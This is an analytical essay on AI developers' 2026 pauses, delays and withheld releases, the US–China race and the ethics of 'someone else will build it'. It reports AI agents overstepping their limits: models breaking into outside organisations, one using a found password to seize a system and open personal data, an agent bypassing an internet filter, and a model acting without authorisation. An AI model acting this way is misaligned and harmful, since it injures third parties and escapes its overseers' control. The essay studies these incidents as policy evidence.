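OpenAI responded by pausing part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two-week pause covered models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived*, a weaker source, says this delayed OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by several weeks. OpenAI began giving the model to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September, according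 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

Other developers then found similar incidents:

- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations.
- Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a mistake in a security test left it connected to the internet.
- Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

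Anthropic later gave more detail on some of its incidents in the documents for its stock market listing. Four models had reached outside systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, because a testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. In one session, an early version of a model kept working at an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system. It changed settings there and opened an individual's personal data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

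By the end of August, Anthropic had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the companies' changes of pace a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

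These summer pauses fail the timing test because they came after outsiders had suffered the break-ins. By late August, the state of Alabama was also investigating OpenAI, so a company that cared only about its legal position might have paused too. In the model by Choi and colleagues, fear of liability alone can stop a competitive firm. But OpenAI stopped for two weeks and still launched its flagship, which contradicts the idea that no company can stop while its rivals are close.

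OpenAI began another pause in September. Press Trust of India reported, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), that an agent in training had bypassed a filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

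OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. An open-ended pause is a bigger commitment than a two-week one, but it is harder for outsiders to check, because only OpenAI can say when it is confident.

### Models kept from the public

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) lists problems with safety, alignment and the way the model handled tasks without authorisation. Accounts differed on whether the release was cancelled or only delayed. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay.

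A month later, Mowshowitz expected OpenAI's next Astra release to be version 6.2. He thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available until then. If he was right, OpenAI left its closest competitor ahead for at least a month because of something it found in its own tests. This is a better example of holding back than the summer pauses, since OpenAI acted before this particular model had hurt anyone.

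OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back. Customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorised, so the faults that made GPT-6.1 Astra dangerous also made it a worse product. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier, so OpenAI had less to lose by skipping an update. A company that shelves a public release can still use the model internally or give it to chosen customers, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI stopped building powerful systems.

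Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. In late October, Mowshowitz described it as still in its evaluation period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the calls for a slowdown, says Google had rolled out four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google advertised it as first in a ranking of coding agents.

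Companies often release products to a few customers first, to find faults or because they lack the computing power to serve everyone. Without evidence that Google lost sales over Argon or held the model back longer than planned, the release looks more like a staged launch than a sacrifice.

### The contract Anthropic lost

In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Claude became the first frontier model allowed to run on the government's classified networks, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Anthropic prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or building it into fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

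Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Besides threatening the contract, the label put pressure on other defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

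Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. xAI had already agreed to such work. So the government spent almost no time without a supplier, as the strong claim predicts.

Altman said the agreement OpenAI signed in Anthropic's place also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted these limits meant much, because OpenAI had agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's public refusal may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without the limits, but if they don't constrain the department, Anthropic lost the business without changing how the military uses AI.

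The refusal itself passes every test, since Anthropic acted alone and in public, before anyone had used Claude in the ways it feared, and the government punished it for doing so. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $35 billion in the year to September by Mowshowitz's reading of its accounts. The label was a larger danger, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that Anthropic described to investors. The dispute also helped Anthropic somewhat, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

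The case is limited evidence on whether developers can refrain from building powerful systems, because Anthropic objected to two uses of a model it had already built and went on building better ones.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

The clearest attempt to slow development itself came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

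Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. In November, after more than two months of work inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, six weeks in late 2026 brings about as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

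That is probably an upper limit. Pretraining is only one stage of the work, and while the company waits, its researchers and chips can improve existing models or prepare the next run.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement.

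A hypothetical example shows how small the step is. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did and is replaced after 60 days. A company that uses the model immediately gets 72 days' worth of research done in that time, measured at the old speed. A company that waits 14 days gets 69.2 days' worth done (14 + 46 × 1.2), about 4% less. The wait would matter more if a new model made research several times faster, which is the case Amodei is worried about. The 60-day minimum wait he wants Congress to impose would remove the whole gain in this example.

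The staffing changes may cost more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. That is about 2% of its staff, though certainly a larger share of the people who can build frontier models. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

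The number of security problems is evidence both that Anthropic did a great deal of work that brought in no revenue and that it had been building some of the world's most capable models on systems with thousands of weaknesses. Amodei said other companies were finding similar numbers.

Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A comparable figure for early 2027 would help outsiders judge the shift. If it is about the same, reassigning staff will have changed less than the announcement suggests.

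### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), published on 26 October. It told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

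A company has reason to be frank in a prospectus because investors can sue over false statements. But long lists of risks are common, Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list was still unusually long. It filled 93 of 335 pages, while the list from SpaceX, which owns xAI, filled 38 of more than 250, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

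Anthropic warned that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. In an earlier draft, the company had said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier, because new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue. It also told investors that its models might improve faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place.

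Anthropic warned that the broader industry might not adopt similar measures, and that its own approach might then leave risks it could not reduce, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry does. The six-week delay is an exception, or perhaps shows that Anthropic treats postponing one training run differently from slowing down in general.

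All this supports the weak claim. Anthropic had every incentive to look attractive to investors, yet it told them that it could lose its position by being cautious, and disclosed that it had been cautious anyway. David Hsu of the Wharton business school, by contrast, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

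Anthropic also wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. If so, some of its restraint is an investment rather than a sacrifice, and competition may encourage that restraint. The company told investors that it did not know what return its spending on safety would bring.

### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against treating the November delay as a sacrifice. Its first argument is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the gap for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

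The prospectus is partial evidence that the delay was real. Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Another commenter expected a whistleblower to come forward if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible at a company where many employees care about safety, but staff who own shares would lose money by speaking out. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could provide stronger evidence by reviewing the November plan now and confirming in January when the run started.

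Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. It has since put the general release of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. The models on sale in November came from training started earlier, so a delay to pretraining would not have affected them. Any commercial cost of the delay will come in 2027, so investors and outsiders have no lost sales to point to until then.

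Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement, which sceptics take as a sign that the delay cost nothing. But MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy, and Tech Trenches admits that it can't separate the two effects. Investors might also welcome a delay that makes theft or a catastrophic accident less likely. A rising share price would then mean that caution was good business, which would weaken both this case as an example of sacrifice and the belief that companies lose out to competitors by being cautious.

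Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was partly selfish, which Amodei played down in his essay. Theft of the weights could let criminals or a hostile government use a dangerous model, but it would also give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable property. A company with no ethical concern might postpone a training run costing many millions of dollars until its security worked. Anthropic mentioned theft in its prospectus, and Amodei gave alignment as a further reason in his essay. Outsiders would learn more from knowing which alignment problems Anthropic had to solve before January than from the length of the delay.

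The timing of several pauses raises the same suspicion. OpenAI's summer pause followed a break-in that another company had made public, and its September pause followed more incidents. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came near product launches or fundraising, though it says it can't prove that anyone planned this. Anthropic launched products and raised money so often that year that almost any announcement would have fallen close to one or the other. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* similarly compares the company's rising value with its dropped promise to pause, but doesn't claim that one caused the other.

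A more serious difficulty is that a company can hold back in one place while speeding up everywhere else. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic who works for the advocacy group Encode, listed ways the company was speeding up, including about $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team to design its own chips, and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including the Mythos delay, the clash with the Defense Department, filtering of biological information so aggressive that it annoys customers, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

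Both lists can be accurate. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, so it could lose six weeks and still be well ahead of where its old pace would have taken it. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, and sometimes does not.

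Rivals did not visibly slow down in response. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon after Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus, but Google must have trained that model earlier, so the launch doesn't show that Google took advantage of the delay. The timing of other developers' next large training runs, compared with their original plans, will be better evidence, but their schedules are as hidden as Anthropic's.

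### The cases against the four tests

| | Did it cost something? | Did the company act alone? | Before harm? | Can outsiders verify it? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 2019** | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after nine months |
| **First Claude, 2022** | Possibly a lot | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in 2023 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025** | About a week | Yes | Yes | Only through press reports | Yes |
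| **Claude Mythos, 2026** | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Yes | Yes | The limited release, but not the wait before it | Yes, in June |
| **Defense Department contract, 2026** | Up to $200 million, plus the damage from the supply chain label | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI took on classified work |
| **OpenAI's summer pauses, 2026** | A few weeks | Yes | No | The break-in, but hardly the pauses | Yes, by 28 August |
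| **Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026** | Several weeks of some work | Yes | No | Hardly | Announced as temporary |
| **OpenAI's September pause, 2026** | Some competitive ground, by its own account | Yes | No | Hardly | OpenAI set no end date |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026** | At least a month behind a rival | Yes | Yes, for this model | The missing release, but not the test results | OpenAI dropped the October release |
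| **Gemini 4 Argon, 2026** | Unclear | Yes | Yes | The restriction, but not the reason | Still under evaluation in late October |
| **Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026** | Perhaps half of a three-month lead | Yes | Yes, though after other incidents | Not yet | No, it runs until at least January |
| **Anthropic's 14-day rule, 2026** | Little so far | Yes | Yes | No | No |

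## Does rivalry with China leave the United States no choice?

The companies that paused or held back in 2026 were all American. A law could slow them all at once, but many American politicians object that China would then take the lead.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It says the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Two months earlier, a New York Times columnist had asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government would pause AI if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up enslaved to AI that China controlled.

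Donald Trump gave the same answer in September 2026, a day after Amodei first called for a slower pace. According to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), he told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said some guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Anews' *Trump says US has vast regulatory power over AI firms* (2026) reports.

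American officials and their advisers disagree about what winning the AI race would mean. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay circulated widely in Washington, expected superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. David Sacks says winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. If Sacks is right, a few months' delay in training the most powerful models might cost American companies some sales, but it would not leave the country defenceless.

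Amodei makes a more moderate version of the argument, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and that if they slow down by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In this version, the United States does have a choice as long as its companies are ahead, and a larger lead gives it more room to slow down.

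### How far behind China is

Three comparisons from the second half of 2026 give very different answers:

| | Leading American models | Leading Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| **Official British and American hacking test, July** | 76.2% on average | 32.2% (Kimi K3) |
| **LiveBench, October** | 83.4 | 81.1 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| **Artificial Analysis index, November** | 65 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

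LiveBench asks questions with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had put the gap at 15% early in the year and 9% in May. But when two models both answer most questions correctly, their scores are weak evidence of how they would compare on harder work. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

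Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores from the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. The index changed its method that autumn and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the new gap reflects the change in method. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

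The hacking test described in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) covers a single skill. But hacking matters more to a military contest than most of what LiveBench measures, and Kimi K3 scored less than half the American average on the test.

Time is the most useful measure of the American lead for decisions about slowing down. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months. These figures compare released models, and American companies have kept some of their strongest models from the public, so the true gap between the two countries' developers may be larger.

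One reason for the gap is a shortage of chips. In November, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

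Chinese developers may also depend on American models. In September, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused them of aggressive distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, American progress is partly driving Chinese progress, and an American slowdown would slow China too, at least for a while. Politicians who complain about distillation therefore have a reason to doubt that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down.

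### How much slowing the lead allows

Even if every American developer had copied Anthropic's six-week delay, they would have used up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and probably less. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that such a delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

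Lifland also estimates that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a wide range, and they assume that companies apply the rule to every small improvement from January 2027. If the estimates are roughly right, the United States could impose the rule on its own companies and still be ahead of China.

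But Lifland doesn't think that would make AI safe. He believes developers need many years to learn to control superintelligence, far longer than any measured lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. So competition with China means the United States can safely slow down alone for only several months, but it still has a choice.

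Some supporters of the race might not accept a slowdown of any length. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy implied that a bigger lead was always better. By that standard, no lead would be large enough to allow a slowdown. Tests have shown Chinese models behind American ones for the past year, yet Americans have kept describing China as catching up.

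Supporters could reasonably reply that tests may miss something and that a reserve is sensible when a mistake could be disastrous. But they would need to say in advance how large the reserve should be. Otherwise, no evidence about China could change the conclusion.

### What China is trying to build

In 2017, the Chinese government set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Its more recent plans mostly emphasize using AI widely. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world as people adopted them rather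 than when somebody first built them.

China's government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a national race to AGI would probably require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time it went public, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

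China's caution may be due more to limited resources than to preference. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it makes little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, they might change course once they had better chips. The absence of a government plan in China is also weak reassurance, because OpenAI developed ChatGPT without one from the American government.

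Belfield suggested looking for secrecy as a sign of a race, and Chinese developers show little of it. They still publish the weights of many of their best models, which a country hiding a crash programme would be unlikely to allow. But The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The evidence so far suggests that several Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier of AI with government support, but that China has no national project to reach superintelligence first.

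### What Chinese developers do about safety

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2, a model that came close to the best American ones, and published its weights. The accompanying report did not mention any pre-release safety tests. The publication Transformer noted that DeepSeek might have run tests without saying so, but called skipping them "extremely irresponsible". Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them once they are published.

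Transformer argued that the omission would strengthen the case for American companies to race and cut corners, since they could ask why they should hold back a dangerous model if others would exist anyway. It also argued that the omission strengthened the case for restricting chip exports and made an international agreement more urgent.

The argument for cutting corners is the weakest of these, because V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. A developer six months ahead reaches each dangerous capability first, and its own carelessness adds to the danger until its rival catches up. Bessent makes a better argument, that a lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead can give defenders time to repair their software, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos did, but that is a reason to use the lead carefully as well as to keep it.

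Chinese developers do take some safety measures. DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and it included safety tests in a paper on its earlier R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025. Chinese regulators also require companies to assess chatbots before offering them to the public, although these checks focus more on political and social content than on weapons or loss of control.

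Signing commitments has not made the models hard to misuse. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre has an interest in making American models look good, but that cannot easily explain so large a difference.

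Outsiders can also use published weights to do some of the testing that a developer leaves out, as British and American officials did with Kimi K3. But this testing comes too late to prevent the release.

Nationality explains only part of the difference between companies. The Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) no lower than the American companies Meta and xAI.

### The Manhattan Trap

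Supporters of a race claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that, if this is true, racing would defeat its own purpose. They accept the claim for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments understand it and put their own survival first. From these assumptions they derive three dangers.

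The first is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the United States finished building the system. The United States could avoid this if China had not realised what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. The United States could also try to work in secret, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but only if the race were very close, and then the United States would have no spare time for safety.

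The next danger is that the country could lose control of the system it builds. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its own country. To get ahead of every rival, it would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving people little time to learn how to control it.

Even if the Americans kept control of the system, the few people who commanded it would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end it in the United States.

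Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, the countries would need very little trust to hold back. A country does better by holding back if the chance *p* that its rival will hold back too is above one ninth, because 10*p* is then more than 2*p* + (1 − *p*).

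That low threshold depends on assuming that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the country would race however much it trusted its rival. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins and that the dangers people warn of won't happen. A leader who believes this would value winning very highly, so the trap gives him no reason to stop.

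Katzke and Futerman also show how a country that fears superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, building looks safer. A deal that reduced the chance of China building below 10% would make not building look safer.

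Supporters of a race could also drop the assumption that the advantage would be sudden and decisive. If AI improves military power gradually, China has less reason to attack and the United States has more time to keep its systems under control. Staying ahead would still be useful, but falling behind for a few months would be less serious, because a country could catch up before its rival could exploit the lead. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States might want a general technological lead, but say it can pursue one without racing to superintelligence.

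A harder objection to answer is that China might not yet grasp what superintelligence would mean but might in a few years, so the United States could try to build it first. That plan depends on China noticing nothing while American leaders talk publicly about winning.

### How talk of a race can start one

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk could make people less willing to discuss risks openly or work with foreigners. An actual race would add pressure to cut corners on safety, and could give the winner too much power.

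Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans had come to treat a race with China for decisive advantage as a fact, although there was little evidence that China was taking part. He feared that the story could become self-fulfilling.

The United States has built weapons before to close a missile gap that did not exist. A similar mistake about China's AI plans could waste money and also lead China to start the programme that Americans feared. The Chinese government would have a reason to start it if American leaders' statements convinced it that the United States was trying to gain permanent dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

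American restrictions on technology may have a similar effect. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher controls lead China to look for ways to pressure the United States, including over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

This possibility also weakens the critics' position, because once both countries are racing, showing that the race began with a mistake won't end it. If China responds to American fears by building a national programme, the danger will be real, and American politicians will be able to say they were right all along. The critics' argument is therefore most useful before that happens. Their evidence about Chinese plans will also need rechecking as those plans change.

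### How companies use the argument

American companies have long used the China argument to oppose rules. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required safety tests for the most powerful models.

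AI companies have also used the rivalry with China to ask for money and favours. According to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In its advice to the government on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the threat to justify every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms".

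A company can benefit from an argument that is true, so none of this shows that China isn't a threat. But rivalry with China evidently doesn't settle which policy the United States should follow, because companies have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic wants the government to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each recommendation suits the company that makes it, though Anthropic's also fits beliefs that Amodei has held for years.

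Amodei and Altman both wrote in 2024 that democracies must stay ahead in AI. In September 2026, when they asked for a slower pace, Trump used the same argument against them, citing China. Spider's Web's *Giganci AI przestraszyli się i chcą zwolnić* (roughly, "The AI giants took fright and want to slow down") summed up his reply as permission to be careful but not to lose.

### What the two governments have agreed

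American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House said the two presidents agreed at the summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) said in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November.

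Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and give each side a direct way to warn the other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Shared testing methods could help with the problem that DeepSeek's release exposed. A warning channel would matter most if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other, and the government there had to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

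The meeting's one specific result was an agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. But keeping a person involved in military operations only limits how armed forces use AI and does not restrict the power of the systems that companies build.

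Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The announcement was still a change from September, when he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. The two leaders' dispute over chips remained unresolved, and they planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies still needed to keep their lead.

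## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", according to Fortune (2023). He repeated the excuse in an interview with Lazarus for The Spectator, but added that until very recently AI's benefits had looked likely to be great. This is a separate defence, because a person who expects a technology to do more good than harm can justify building it without mentioning anybody else. The replaceability argument holds that building something is permissible or makes no difference because someone else would build it anyway. It matters only to someone who thinks that building it might otherwise be wrong.

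The argument is that if someone else will build it anyway, it is permissible for me to build it. Even if someone else will, this conclusion follows only if nothing matters except the difference an act makes to what happens. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, accept something close to this, but their critics don't. Both sides have tested their views on the case of a scientist offered a job making weapons.

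### The weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this case in a 1975 paper, which the journal Etyka republished in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (roughly, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"; Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist working on chemical and biological weapons admits that his country would do better to abandon the research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't.

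Glover pointed out that this argument would also excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone else will always be willing to do it, and hardly anyone would accept the argument in those cases. But he found it hard to refute because he was a consequentialist. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute it, because a full description of the scientist's choice includes the equally qualified replacement who is waiting. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the same weapons would still get made.

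Glover thought the better reply was to look for consequences the scientist had left out. If he refuses, he can look for useful research, whereas the applicant he would have displaced may not care whether his work is useful. Refusing on principle can also lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may be hard to confine to the laboratory.

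These side effects don't always settle the matter. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. But a famous person's refusal can influence many people, so the excuse is weakest for people like Hinton and the heads of AI companies, whose refusals would make news around the world.

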